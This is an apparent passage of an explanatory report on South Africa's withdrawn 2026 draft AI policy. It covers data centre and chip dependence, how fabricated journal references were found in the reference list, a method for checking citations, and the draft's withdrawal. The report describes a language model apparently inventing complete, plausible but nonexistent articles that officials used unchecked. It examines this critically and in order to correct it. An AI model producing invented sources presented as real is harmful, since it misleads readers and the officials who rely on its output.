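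Burger-Smidt also called South Africa's rules on sending data abroad "comparatively undeveloped" and saw nothing in the draft to improve them. Section 72 of POPIA permits a transfer on several grounds, one of which is that a law or contract binds the recipient to protect the data adequately. Britain and the EU have established tools for these transfers, such as standard contracts and formal decisions on which countries are safe. POPIA draws heavily on a 1995 EU directive, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so the European tools would probably have been fairly easy to adapt.

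### Who owns the data centres and the clouds

In October 2025 TechCentral ranked South Africa's ten largest data centres by floor space. Together they can supply 278 megawatts to computing equipment, and Teraco's four sites account for 186, or two-thirds. Digital Realty, a property company listed in New York, owns 55% of Teraco, according to Daily Maverick's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories* (2026). Africa Data Centres, with 40 megawatts, belongs to the African technology group Cassava Technologies, but in early 2026 its South African operations were about to come under the joint control of Stanlib, a South African asset manager.

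These companies mostly rent out space with power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, which gives the tenants more control over the data. Adams (2026), in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*, lists Google, Amazon and Oracle as having cloud regions (groups of data centres from which a company sells computing and storage) in the country. Microsoft plans to spend R5.4 billion, about $300 million, on cloud and AI infrastructure by the end of 2027, on top of an earlier R20.4 billion. TechCentral's ranking misprinted the R5.4 billion as US dollars.

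Huawei operates three data centres in South Africa. Adams writes that in 2025 it was offering African executives its cloud bundled with a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in some cases at a reported discount of more than 90%.

The draft's reference list includes submissions on the 2024 framework from the South African arms of Microsoft and Huawei, and one from Eskom, the state electricity company. The draft does not describe what any of them asked for, so readers cannot use it to trace either position in section 9.1.2 to a supplier.

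Keeping data in South Africa gives the country only part of the control DCDT wanted. If a provincial health department stores patient records with an American cloud company in Johannesburg, the records stay in the country and POPIA applies. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can use a court order to obtain data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it. The company can also raise its prices or withdraw the service. Mohapeloa (2026), in *SA needs sovereign tech infrastructure, not just foreign server farms*, argued that hosting foreign data centres does not make the country autonomous, and proposed closer alignment with the EU, which has similar worries.

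### Chips and American export rules

Local owners still have to buy their chips from a supplier. An AI factory is a data centre designed for the heavy parallel computing that AI needs, and Nvidia, the American chip designer, has heavily promoted the term, according to Launch Base Africa's *Nvidia joins Google in backing Cassava's African supercomputing play* (2025). DCDT used this supplier's marketing term for a measure meant to make the country more independent.

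TechCentral reported that Cassava planned to install 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa and 12,000 across the continent over three to four years, at a price of $45,000 to $60,000 each. The South African chips alone would cost between $135 million and $180 million. The project was due to start by June 2025. In March 2026, Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* said the company was "deploying" it. Nvidia, the main supplier, has also invested in Cassava and owns part of it.

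Altron, a South African technology company, runs an AI factory on Nvidia hardware in a Teraco building. Teraco's chief executive told TechCentral that this ensured data sovereignty. That is true in the sense that the data stays in the country, but one American company designed the chips and another owns most of Teraco.

Some capacity is more clearly local. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), points to a state-owned high-performance computing centre that the region already shares. It also mentions InkubaLM, a language model for isiZulu, isiXhosa and other African languages that African teams built and own. South Africa's data centre capacity is small by world standards. NTU, a university in Singapore, put the total at 408 megawatts (NTU, 2025), while OpenAI plans up to 10,000 for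 its Stargate project in the United States.

The US government can decide who may buy the most advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which would have capped chip imports by most countries, including South Africa. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, though in October TechCentral still cited it as a reason Microsoft could bring Nvidia chips into the country more easily. When announcing the rescission, the US Commerce Department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls, so a South African buyer who switched to Chinese hardware might still be subject to American rules.

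If chip exports were banned in the future, the chips already in South Africa would keep working, but their owners could not easily add to or replace them. Losing access to a foreign cloud or model would have a more sudden effect. TechCentral's April report described a slower risk, that a department choosing a cloud platform or network supplier today may be committing itself to one side if American and Chinese technical standards keep diverging. In March, Ralph Mupita, the head of the mobile operator MTN, had given a similar warning about 6G networks.

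### How much independence the country could afford

The contrary view partly addressed an earlier criticism in the Press Council's *Scaffolding for the South Africa National AI Policy Framework*, which said the 2024 framework overlooked how far a few firms in the United States, Europe and China control AI hardware. The paper recommended trade agreements to secure long-term access to that hardware.

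Adams, a researcher in AI law, thought DCDT was still wasting a strong bargaining position. South Africa has the largest data centre market in Africa and, by Adams's figure, about 88% of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, which are needed in parts of the chip supply chain. Adams wanted every foreign investment in computing above R500 million to meet minimum terms such as data sovereignty guarantees and technology transfer.

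The case for using market access as leverage is stronger than the case for using minerals. Carmakers buy most platinum-group metals, for catalytic converters, so an export restriction would probably hurt South African mines much more than Nvidia. Minimum terms would be easy to write, and Microsoft's new investment is more than ten times Adams's threshold. Some companies might respond by building elsewhere, but customers who need fast connections or local storage would give them a reason to stay.

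Others doubted that a state could enforce terms on suppliers it could not do without. Maetsa (2026), in *Sovereignty AI*, asked whether a country can govern AI responsibly without enough control over the energy, chips, computing and data behind it. SAIIA called the sovereignty of South Africa and its peers "rented". By contrast, JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026), published two months before the draft, argued that local AI factories would not bring sovereignty without specific laws on AI. I see no real conflict between these views, because the local owner of a data centre can misuse data too, and a law is of limited use against an indispensable supplier.

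Cost was the main objection to going further. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) noted that the draft's goals depended on infrastructure that needed significant investment, and suggested public-private partnerships. Demand was also uncertain. Greg Hatfield of NTT Data, a data centre operator, told TechCentral in 2025 that it was too early to expect major AI investment in South Africa, because companies take seven to ten years to adopt a new technology widely and most of his clients were still experimenting. If the state built ahead of demand, its machines could sit idle and soon be out of date.

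At the exchange rate implied by Microsoft's figures, 3,000 Nvidia chips would cost roughly R2.4 billion to R3.2 billion, less than the Road Accident Fund spends in a month. The government could afford that, but it would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and replacements, and 3,000 chips are far too few to train a leading model. SAIIA therefore advised against trying to match the big cloud companies. It recommended pooling computing power within the region, backing small open-source models and negotiating better access.

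In an open letter that TechCentral published on 16 April, the investor Stafford Masie complained that the government had proposed seven institutions before committing any public money to computing. To strengthen sovereignty, he proposed using open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. A department could run such a model on its own servers, and no foreign company could switch it off. SAIIA agreed this was a real gain but pointed out that the model would still need someone else's chips and that Chinese developers had begun to hold back their best systems.

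Masie also disputed the draft's reason for sending work offshore. Peak electricity demand in March 2026 was about 26.5 gigawatts, while available capacity regularly exceeded 28. The 408 megawatts reported for the whole country equal about 1.5% of that peak. These figures weaken DCDT's argument, although Masie invests in energy infrastructure for data centres and would benefit from the policy he recommends. *SA's data centre boom exposes a dangerous digital governance paradox* (Muzengeza and Swart, 2026) reports that two complexes Cape Town has approved would need 174 megawatts, as well as billions of litres of water in a dry country. The electricity surplus may not last. SAIIA cites Eskom's projections of shortfalls as coal plants retire, and Masie also expects them.

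The government was still pursuing both aims in November 2026. President Cyril Ramaphosa told a South African delegation in Silicon Valley that the country must not merely consume technology controlled elsewhere (Nkosi, 2026, *Ramaphosa urges South Africa to build its own AI industry*). In Cape Town that week, the deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, welcomed tens of billions of rands in planned investment from global cloud providers and other data centre operators. He said in the same speech that much of the value of African users' data was still leaving the continent (Tredger, 2026, *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty*).

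## How the invented references were found, 24 to 25 April 2026

For two weeks, comment on the draft dealt with its institutions, regulators and reliance on foreign technology. Readers then turned to the reference list on its last eight pages. On Friday 24 April, a campaign group called Article One wrote to the minister, saying that six of the listed works did not exist. On Saturday 25 April, News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) gave five examples of invented references, with replies from journal editors, and put the total at six or more.

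### Article One's letter and the News24 report

Article One first wrote to the minister to ask for a longer comment period. Its executive director, Tyronne McCrindle, argued that the draft was technical and gave too little background on the effects of AI. McCrindle writes in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that a few days later someone reported that the reference list contained a journal that did not exist. McCrindle does not name the person. A closer check found six sources that seemed to be fabricated.

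The minister's office then replied that it could not commit to an extension. McCrindle wrote back with the six entries and argued that the public now needed extra time to verify the references too. Zackie Achmat, a well-known activist, published part of this letter, and MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) printed the six entries from it.

News24 published its report on 25 April, but the web address contains the date 24 April, probably because the newsroom created the page that day. MyBroadband and Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* both place the report one day after Article One's letter. *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft ...* also dates it 25 April and names the reporters as Brederode and Moser. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on failures and harms involving AI, has reproduced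 the report's full text.

It is not clear who spotted the problem first. Three editors had answered News24 by the time it published, so its reporters were probably already at work when McCrindle sent the letter. They may have had the same tip or found the entries themselves.

### The five published examples

News24 went through all 67 entries. For those that looked like journal articles, its reporters checked whether the journal existed and whether it had published the article. They searched for titles, looked for articles in the cited issues, and wrote to editors.

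Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, helped by checking three citations by hand, and concluded that the works did not exist. He then put the same three to an AI tool, which returned the result "not found in common academic databases". This adds little to Fourie's own check, because a language model can be wrong about which works exist, which is how the problem arose, and News24 does not say whether this one searched any databases.

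The table shows the five examples, with the numbers and full titles from the gazetted list.

| Entry | Where the list places it | What News24 found | What the journal's editor replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: "Challenges and Opportunities in Regulating AI: Perspectives from South Africa", by Babatunde and Mnguni (2023) | *AI Policy Journal*, vol. 2, no. 3, pp. 143–156 | No evidence that the journal exists; no article with this title in any major journal | No editor to ask |
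| 9: "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability", by Burman and Sewpersadh (2022) | *South African Journal of Philosophy*, vol. 41, no. 2, pp. 207–217 | The journal is real | Dominic Griffiths, managing editor: the journal published no such article, and nobody named Burman has ever published in it |
| 10: "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa", by Cavaliere, McGregor and Hersh (2022) | *AI & Society*, vol. 37, no. 4, pp. 565–583 | No trace of the article on Google Scholar | Karamjit Gill, editor-in-chief: "can't locate the publication of this article" |
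| 33: "Digital Rights and AI Governance in Africa: A Focus on Ethical and Legal Challenges", by Karr and Smith (2023) | *Journal of African Law*, vol. 67, no. 1, pp. 95–108 | The journal is real, but the article is not in that issue and does not seem to be in any other journal | None reported |
| 56: "The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa", by Smith and Mahomed (2021) | *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, vol. 18, no. 3, pp. 313–329 | The article does not exist, according to the journal | Louise Simpson, managing editor: no article with that title, or by those authors together, in any issue |

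The evidence is strongest for entries 9 and 56, because Griffiths and Simpson ruled out the article and, in different ways, the authors. Gill's reply was more cautious, but an editor-in-chief's failure to find an article in the journal's own records is good evidence that it is not there. For entry 33, News24 had only its own search. It printed the title without the part after the colon, but a search for the short form should also have found the full title.

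An editor can establish that a journal never published an article, but has no special knowledge of how the false entry arose. Griffiths called entry 9 "definitely an AI hallucination". News24 was more careful and described AI as the most likely explanation, which seems right. A careless human author usually garbles the details of a real work, but these entries give complete, tidy details for works that don't exist. Someone could have made them up deliberately, but there is no obvious reason to do so.

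The African Mirror's *South Africa's AI policy cited fake research, created by AI* sorts the fabricated references into those that cite journals that do not exist and those that cite real journals that never published the article. Only entry 5 has an invented journal, so an official who checked only that each journal was real would have caught one of the five.

### Why News24 said "at least six"

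News24 wrote that it could not verify "beyond any doubt" how many of the references were fictitious. It noted that some entries were submissions to the government or did not claim to be academic articles, and these are harder to check. A journal's contents list or editor can confirm that an article exists, but no outside index covers the comments that a bank or a private citizen sent to a department. Only the sender or DCDT could confirm that such a document existed. McCrindle asked the minister for copies of the submissions, mainly to see how far companies had influenced the policy.

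The report gives five examples and does not identify a sixth. Article One's letter, as MyBroadband printed it, does name six works, but they are a slightly different set. Four of them (entries 5, 9, 10 and 56) also appear among the News24 examples. Article One left out Karr and Smith and added two others:

- Entry 19: "Accountability and Transparency in African AI Policies: Lessons from South Africa", by Etale and Naidoo (2021), in the *African Journal of Public Affairs*.
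- Entry 22: "AI Ethics in South Africa: Implications for Trust and Fairness in AI", by I. Fourie and Botha (2021), in the *African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development*. The I. Fourie of this entry is not the Johan Fourie who helped News24.

Together the two lists name seven different works. Later accounts that mention "the six" fake references may therefore mean different things.

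Entries 19 and 22 are probably invented too. They have the same format and kind of title as the five in the table, and Article One could not find them. But the evidence against them is weaker, because neither Article One's letter nor the News24 report includes a reply from the editors of the two journals named in these entries. They are best described as reported false, whereas entries 9 and 56 have been disowned by the journals themselves.

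The government did not give a number either. When Malatsi withdrew the draft, the statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) confirmed "various fictitious sources" but did not list them.

### What the 67 entries are

explain.co.za wrote of at least six false references among 67 academic ones, and The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* similarly has "6 of its 67 academic citations". This is wrong, because most of the 67 are not academic works. WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa's AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* puts it correctly: at least six academic citations in a list of 67 items.

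The list that the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gazetted breaks down as follows.

| Kind of entry | Number | Named as false by News24 or Article One |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions on the 2024 framework | 28 | 0 |
| Articles with a named journal and a volume number | 16 | 7 |
| Everything else: reports, books, working papers, a standard, press articles, law firms' notes | 23 | 0 |
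| Total | 67 | 7 |

The 28 submissions come from bodies such as the Banking Association, the City of Cape Town, Kaspersky and the Information Regulator, and from a few individuals. DCDT said it had received 32, so either four are missing from the list or some senders wrote more than once. The middle row depends slightly on definitions. For example, the entry for an article by El Hadi links to a journals website but does not name the journal, so it is in the bottom row here.

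How bad the problem looks depends heavily on the total used. Seven false works are 10% of the whole list of 67, 18% of the 39 entries that are not submissions, and 44% of the journal articles. DLA Piper wrote that at least 10% of the references "to academic sources" were fictitious, which is true but much too low, probably because the firm divided by all 67.

The seven are also the only journal articles about Africa in the list. The other nine are mostly technical, on subjects such as deep learning, neural networks and the classification of heart scans. Without the seven, the list has no journal research on how South Africa or any other African country should govern AI. It still has other South African material, such as a university working paper on digital platforms and employment, recommendations from the National Advisory Council on Innovation, and the report of the Presidential Commission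 on the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

A careful proofreader could have picked out the seven by eye, because none of them has a digital object identifier (DOI), a link or a journal registration number. Of the nine other journal articles, eight have a DOI and the ninth has its journal's registration number.

They also have quotation marks around their titles, as do only four other entries in the list. Those four are press articles, a law firm's commentary and a Human Rights Watch publication, and have no links either. The shared style suggests that someone added all eleven from one source, separately from the rest. It does not show that the other four are false, and neither News24 nor Article One named any of them.

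### Listed at the end but never cited

None of the draft's 24 footnotes cites any of the seven works. The first 22 are in section 1.5, which defines artificial intelligence, machine learning and deep learning. Footnote 23 is for the Futures Triangle, and footnote 24 gives the source of a long quotation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

After that there are no footnotes, including in the chapters on regulation, governance and the six pillars, which contain nearly all of the proposals. Even the forecast that AI will contribute about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030 has no source. The footnotes cite 15 of the 39 entries that are not submissions, and the other 24 appear only in the list.

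As a result, nobody can trace a particular sentence in the draft to an invented article. The seven works made the policy look better researched than it was, especially on African questions. In academic writing, a reference list normally contains only works the author has cited. A bibliography may also include background reading, and DCDT might have defended the uncited entries that way, but its staff could not have read articles that do not exist.

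The lack of footnotes also made the errors harder to notice. Readers who doubt a claim often look up its source, but no claim in the draft cited any of the seven invented references, so only someone reading the reference list itself would have come across them.

### Wrong details in references to real works

Several other entries contain wrong details, but correcting them leads to real works. These mistakes are easy to confuse with inventions now that readers distrust the list.

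Entry 30 is ISO/IEC 20546:2019, an international standard that the list describes as covering artificial intelligence concepts and terminology. The standard is real, but its title is "Big data — Overview and vocabulary". The AI vocabulary is in a different standard, ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, whose title is close to the list's description.

Entry 54 is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the best-known textbook in the field. The list misspells Stuart Russell's surname and dates the third edition to 2021. The third edition came out around 2010, and the fourth came out in 2020 with a 2021 copyright date, so the entry mixes the two.

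Smaller slips of the same sort run through the list:

- Entry 24, a chapter of a standard book on deep learning, treats the first names of two of its authors as surnames. Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville become "Yoshua, B." and "Aaron, C.", although the list names Bengio correctly in entry 37.
- Entry 2 gives the economist Pascual Restrepo the initial R.
- Entry 40 misspells one of the authors of a McKinsey report and links to the German version of the page.
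- Entry 27 runs two separate works together under one number, a Human Rights Watch publication from 2022 and an article on the news site IT-Online from 2024.

People make errors like these when they copy references in a hurry, and reference software produces them too. The errors show that nobody edited the list very carefully, but they are not evidence that AI wrote it.

Footnote 23 is harder to classify. It attributes the Futures Triangle to a 2008 article by Sohail Inayatullah, "The Futures Triangle: Tracing the outline of the future", in volume 13 of the *Journal of Futures Studies*. The reference list doesn't include this article, but has a different one by Inayatullah, from 2023, with a DOI. Inayatullah did devise the triangle, and described it in a 2008 article, "Six pillars", but in another journal, *Foresight*. The footnote could be a garbled reference to "Six pillars" or an eighth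 invented reference. Neither News24 nor Article One raised it. The contents page of the *Journal of Futures Studies* would show whether the cited article exists.

If the 2008 article is invented, it would be the only false reference cited for a statement in the text. The statement would still be supported, because the 2023 article covers the same framework.

### The department's first reply

Before publication, News24 asked DCDT whether it had used an AI tool to draft the body of the policy, the citations or both, and asked for evidence that the articles existed. In its reply, as reported, the department gave no evidence and did not answer the question about AI. It said it was reviewing the accuracy of the list and how the "minor referencing discrepancies" might have happened, and that it needed time to establish where they came from. It added that the draft had gone through many versions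 since 2024 and had drawn on research, expert input and discussions with industry.

DCDT nonetheless told News24 that "these technical referencing matters" did not affect the draft's "substance, integrity or policy direction". It was too early to say so, because DCDT did not yet know how the false works had got into the document and so could not know what else had got in the same way. In its reply, DCDT also called the document the "Draft National AI Policy Framework", which combines the names of the draft policy and the 2024 framework.

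A better argument for the department would have been that no footnote cited the suspect works, so none of the proposals depended on them. That would have answered the point about substance, but not the one about integrity. In the statement carried by SAnews the next day, Malatsi contradicted the department, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue".

The two academics who spoke to News24 focused more on supervision than on the technology. Fourie was surprised by the apparent lack of oversight, but not that a model had invented references. Fourie said that governments, firms and academics already use these tools, and that their value depends on close human supervision. Fourie also expected the invented references to cast doubt on the whole document.

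Anné Verhoef, a philosophy professor who directs the AI Hub at North-West University, called fictitious sources in research "indicative of irresponsible use of AI". Verhoef also objected that the draft did not disclose any use of AI, and said this might be unethical. Disclosing that a model had helped with the references would have given readers a reason to check them.

McCrindle went further and took the false sources as a strong sign that a language model had drafted the policy. They are much better evidence that a model was used for the reference list than for the text, because someone can write 78 pages without a chatbot and then ask one for a few more sources.

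### How to check a citation in a few minutes

In September 2026 Malatsi admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography" (Whitehead, 2026, *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*). At three minutes each, one person could have checked all 16 journal articles in under an hour. The method below is close to what the News24 reporters did, with a few additions.

1. If the reference has a DOI, enter it on the DOI system's lookup page and compare the title and authors with those in the reference. A model can attach a real DOI to an invented article, so a DOI that works is not enough.
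2. If there is no DOI, search for the title in quotation marks on Google Scholar or in Crossref, a database in which most academic publishers register their articles. If nothing comes up, try again without the subtitle. A Google Scholar result marked as a citation only shows that someone else has cited the work. False references can spread this way from one paper to another.
3. Go to the journal's own website and open the volume and issue. The article should be in the contents list, on the pages given. The volume should also match the year.
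4. If the journal has no website, search for it in the ISSN Portal, the international register of periodicals. An unknown title with no registration number is probably invented.
5. If there is still doubt, write to the editor. Authors' own publication lists, usually on a university page, can help in the meantime.

Entry 9 has no DOI, so the reader searches for its title and quickly finds that there is no such article. The *South African Journal of Philosophy* is real, which might reassure someone in a hurry, but the article is not in volume 41, number 2, or in any other issue. A search for the title of entry 54 finds the textbook at once, although the misspelled name and wrong edition make that entry look worse than entry 9 at first.

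The second step can also miss genuine articles, because databases cover small journals unevenly, including many African ones. Anyone checking Etale and Naidoo's article should therefore look at the contents pages of the *African Journal of Public Affairs*, or ask its editor, before calling it invented.

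## The withdrawal, from the minister's statement to the gazette notice of June 2026

On Saturday 25 April, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies was still calling the false references a technical matter. Malatsi had announced the withdrawal of the whole draft by 20:01 on Sunday, when SAnews posted the story. It took another 47 days to make the withdrawal official, which required a Cabinet decision and a second notice in the Government Gazette.

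### The weekend of 25 and 26 April

In his first response, posted on X on Saturday, Malatsi said he had asked the director-general to investigate and act against anyone responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. He presented the problem as one of staff conduct and did not withdraw the draft, which stayed open for comment.

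TechCentral reported on Sunday that politicians from rival camps wanted the draft scrapped, including the ANC chair of the portfolio committee and Phumzile van Damme, a former DA communications spokesperson who left the party in 2021. Van Damme held both the department and the ministry responsible, rejected any attempt to blame a junior official, and warned that the failure could become a global story. Dean Macpherson, the DA minister of public works, defended Malatsi by accusing the committee chair of grandstanding. In the exchange quoted in *Minister Solly Malatsi's withdrawal of draft national AI policy* (Tembo, 2026), Macpherson did not argue for keeping the draft.

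Little is known about what changed inside the department. Malatsi wrote only that "internal questions" had confirmed the report. Staff answered those questions over a long weekend, as Monday was Freedom Day, a public holiday. One day was enough time to search for a handful of titles, but hardly enough to find out who had added them or what else in the draft had come from the same tool.

In May, Malatsi told MPs that the undisclosed use of AI was discovered only after News24's report prompted internal checks, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. The department had received earlier warnings about the references themselves in News24's questions and Article One's letter.

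### What Malatsi said

Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) reproduces the full statement of fewer than 200 words that Malatsi posted on X. He confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and said they had compromised the draft's "integrity and credibility". This reversed DCDT's defence of the draft's integrity in its reply to News24. Malatsi said nothing about the draft's substance, which DCDT had also defended.

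The minister said that unverified AI-generated citations were "the most plausible explanation", which Moonstone rightly described as a likely cause and not a finding. By Tuesday he was more definite. Goba (2026), in *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*, reported him as saying that an internal investigation had established that AI tools were used to draw up the draft.

Malatsi promised "consequence management", the public service's term for disciplinary action, for the people responsible for drafting and for quality assurance. The promise therefore covered the managers who should have caught the invented references as well as whoever added them.

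The minister concluded that the use of AI needs "vigilant human oversight", which is true but rather general. The draft had already passed through officials, an impact assessment, five Cabinet clusters and Cabinet itself, but apparently nobody involved had the job of opening the sources. Giving that job to one named person would probably have helped more than adding another layer of review.

Malatsi, one of the overseers, said in the statement that the department had fallen short. The next day, on the public broadcaster SABC, he apologised to the country and said government, "particularly as the executive authority", had to take responsibility for the weak oversight. In public service law, the executive authority is usually the minister. He said he had reviewed the policy many times and "we missed this", MyBroadband reported. He also promised to restore the draft's integrity before publishing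 it again.

He did not give a date for a new version. The statement also did not cover what would happen to comments already sent or, as Moonstone noted, whether the consultation would start again.

### Why a post on X did not complete the withdrawal

Cabinet had approved the draft for comment, and a notice in the Gazette recorded that approval. Malatsi announced the withdrawal on X, but his post could not change the Cabinet decision or the notice.

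No statute appears to prescribe how a minister withdraws a draft policy. Under the Interpretation Act of 1957, whoever has the power to make regulations can also revoke them, in the same manner and with the same consents. A draft policy is not a regulation, so the Act does not strictly apply, but the government followed the same pattern by going back to Cabinet and then to the Gazette.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
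|---|---|
| 26 April | Malatsi announces the withdrawal on X |
| 28 April | Malatsi informs the portfolio committee by letter |
| 26 May | DCDT explains the withdrawal to the committee |
| 4 June | Malatsi signs the withdrawal notice |
| 5 June | Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, announces Cabinet's approval |
| 10 June | The original deadline for comments passes |
| 12 June | The notice appears in the Gazette and takes effect |

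Malatsi had withdrawn the draft because its references had damaged its credibility, but Ntshavheni gave a different reason when she announced Cabinet's decision. She said the withdrawal would allow "a rework of the AI policy" so that it achieved its goals and set national standards for the ethical use of AI, SAnews reported. Cabinet's wording suggested that the content needed work too, though Ntshavheni did not identify any proposal that Cabinet wanted to change.

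The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), published as Notice 3978 in Gazette 54840, is two sentences long. In it, Malatsi withdrew Notice 3880 and declared the draft withdrawn "in its entirety effective from the date of publication", which most naturally means 12 June, when the new notice was published. Unlike the April notice, it does not cite the Constitution or mention Cabinet, and it gives no reason for the withdrawal. It calls Notice 3880 a Government Notice, although it was a General Notice, which is a separate series. The Gazette number and date leave no doubt about which document Malatsi meant.

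MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026) found it unclear why such a short notice took a month and a half. The need for Cabinet approval explains part of the delay. Malatsi signed on a Thursday and the regular Gazette comes out on Fridays, which accounts for the last eight days. Most of the delay came before Cabinet's decision. Cabinet usually meets every two weeks, so it could probably have decided in May, and the government has not explained why it did not.

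### The weeks in between, and the comments already sent

The minister's statement on 26 April ended the draft politically, but the withdrawal took formal effect only on 12 June. Until then, the public could still find an invitation in the Gazette to comment by email, with a deadline of 16:00 on 10 June. The consultation therefore formally ran its full term, although in practice it lasted 16 days.

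Almost everyone treated the draft as withdrawn once the minister announced it. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of regulation, lists the draft as revoked on 26 April. Parliament called its May hearing a briefing on the withdrawal, and DCDT presented a panel of experts there who would review "the withdrawn document". The hearing took place more than a week before Ntshavheni announced that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal. Cabinet was very unlikely to refuse, but DCDT was acting on a decision that was not yet final. The law firm Michalsons (2026) told clients they were in "a holding pattern".

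The difference between the two dates hardly mattered to companies because the draft had never bound them. The Next Web wrote that the scandal left South Africa without an AI governance framework. Fasken pointed out that the 2024 framework was still in place and expected it to shape the next draft, without much change in direction. It advised organisations to use the framework as a guide for their own rules instead of waiting. The framework is a set of principles that nobody could enforce against them.

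The April notice invited comment on a particular text, and neither Malatsi's statement nor the June notice contains any instruction about the comments already submitted. DCDT could still use them. It had used submissions on the 2024 framework when it wrote the draft, and most comments on the proposed regulators, for example, would remain relevant if those proposals survived. But the withdrawal left DCDT with no consultation to conclude, so anyone who wants to be sure of being heard on the next version should write again.

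The submissions could still be disclosed after the withdrawal. Under the April notice, people who sent comments were deemed to have agreed to their disclosure on request, unless they objected on grounds in the Promotion of Access to Information Act. The Act applies to records that a department holds, even if the policy they concern has been withdrawn.

The ANC's study group on communications, which consists of the party's MPs on the portfolio committee, had been preparing its own public hearings to gather views for a submission to DCDT before 10 June. The draft was withdrawn before the hearings could take place, according to the ANC Parliamentary Caucus' *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so those comments never reached DCDT.

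### Reactions to the decision

Hardly anyone objected to the withdrawal itself, but the parties disagreed over whether it was enough. The ANC's MPs called it a "forced withdrawal" and wanted Malatsi to appear before the committee as soon as possible, account for the internal review, and redraft the policy through a consultation led by human experts. MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026) observed that the ANC's statement did not mention the role of its Cabinet ministers and President Ramaphosa in approving the draft.

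The uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) Party, the largest opposition party, said that Malatsi could not "simply withdraw the document" and promise discipline as if this were a minor internal matter, Tembo reported. It also accused him of blaming the tool for the incompetence of its users. The second charge was a little unfair, because in his statement Malatsi had blamed the failure to verify the citations.

Malatsi's letter to the committee and the ANC's statement are both dated 28 April. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*, DCDT said the letter went out first. In the letter, Malatsi asked to appear once the investigation and a corrective plan were complete, while the ANC wanted him to appear sooner.

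Van Damme's warning that this would become a global story came true by Monday, when Reuters carried Peyton's report, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*. African Business' *South Africa's AI policy withdrawn after AI-generated citations found* (2026) called the withdrawal an embarrassing setback. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) said the episode raised questions about the state's ability to regulate AI, but added that American courts and European universities had also been caught out. The Next Web went further, asking whether a department that could not verify its own sources could evaluate AI systems. Checking a journal's contents page takes no technical skill, so the failure is much better evidence of poor quality control than of ignorance about AI, though a regulator needs both good quality control and knowledge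 of AI.

Lawyers who advise businesses worried more about delay. DLA Piper expected the policy to miss its original timetable, "potentially by a considerable margin", and advised companies to keep preparing under existing law. Lucien Pierce, a technology lawyer quoted in Africa Legal's *A massive embarrassment* (2026), predicted that the public would wait six to twelve months for the next version. Pierce wanted the regulators of finance, communications, data protection and competition to issue directives and guidelines in the meantime. This was practical because those regulators can already issue guidance under their own statutes, without a national AI policy.

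### Correcting the list or starting again

DCDT could instead have published a correction in the Gazette, removed the false entries and extended the deadline. No footnote cited those entries, so removing them would not have changed any proposal, and the consultation was meant to improve the draft anyway.

Article One had originally asked for a longer comment period, not a withdrawal. After the announcement, McCrindle commended Malatsi for acting quickly.

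Days after the withdrawal, News24 reported more than 100 false references in a Department of Home Affairs white paper on immigration. The department kept the white paper. It said its proposals were "not materially affected" because the false entries were in a standalone list, MyBroadband reported. DCDT had taken much the same position on 25 April and could have kept to it.

Pierce thought the draft was well considered and suited to South African conditions, and warned against "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". This was an argument for keeping the content, which the government could do whether or not it withdrew the draft.

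The best reason for withdrawing the draft was that the government could not vouch for the rest of the text. On 26 April it had confirmed that some references were false but did not know how they had got in. Keeping the consultation open would have meant asking the public to do the government's checking. Schutters saw the withdrawal as a way to stop people commenting on a compromised document. Naomi Thompson, the founder of the Legal Innovation Summit, told Africa Legal that the withdrawal was "the right call" and an example of accountability.

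Others hoped for improvements beyond the references. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026) described the withdrawal as an opportunity rather than a setback. It wanted those running the next process to disclose any use of AI, document their sources and methods, and submit AI-assisted work to independent experts. Ndlovu (2026), in *The AI policy that AI broke*, hoped for a policy based more on practical experience and less on abstract theory.

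Malatsi's plan fell between correcting the draft and starting again. He told Parliament in May that only a full reset could protect the policy's integrity, The Citizen reported. But he also said that much of the substance had not been widely contested before the false references came to light, which is a better reason to correct the draft than to abandon it. That claim also understated the criticism, because Stafford Masie and others had attacked the proposed institutions in the two weeks before the discovery.

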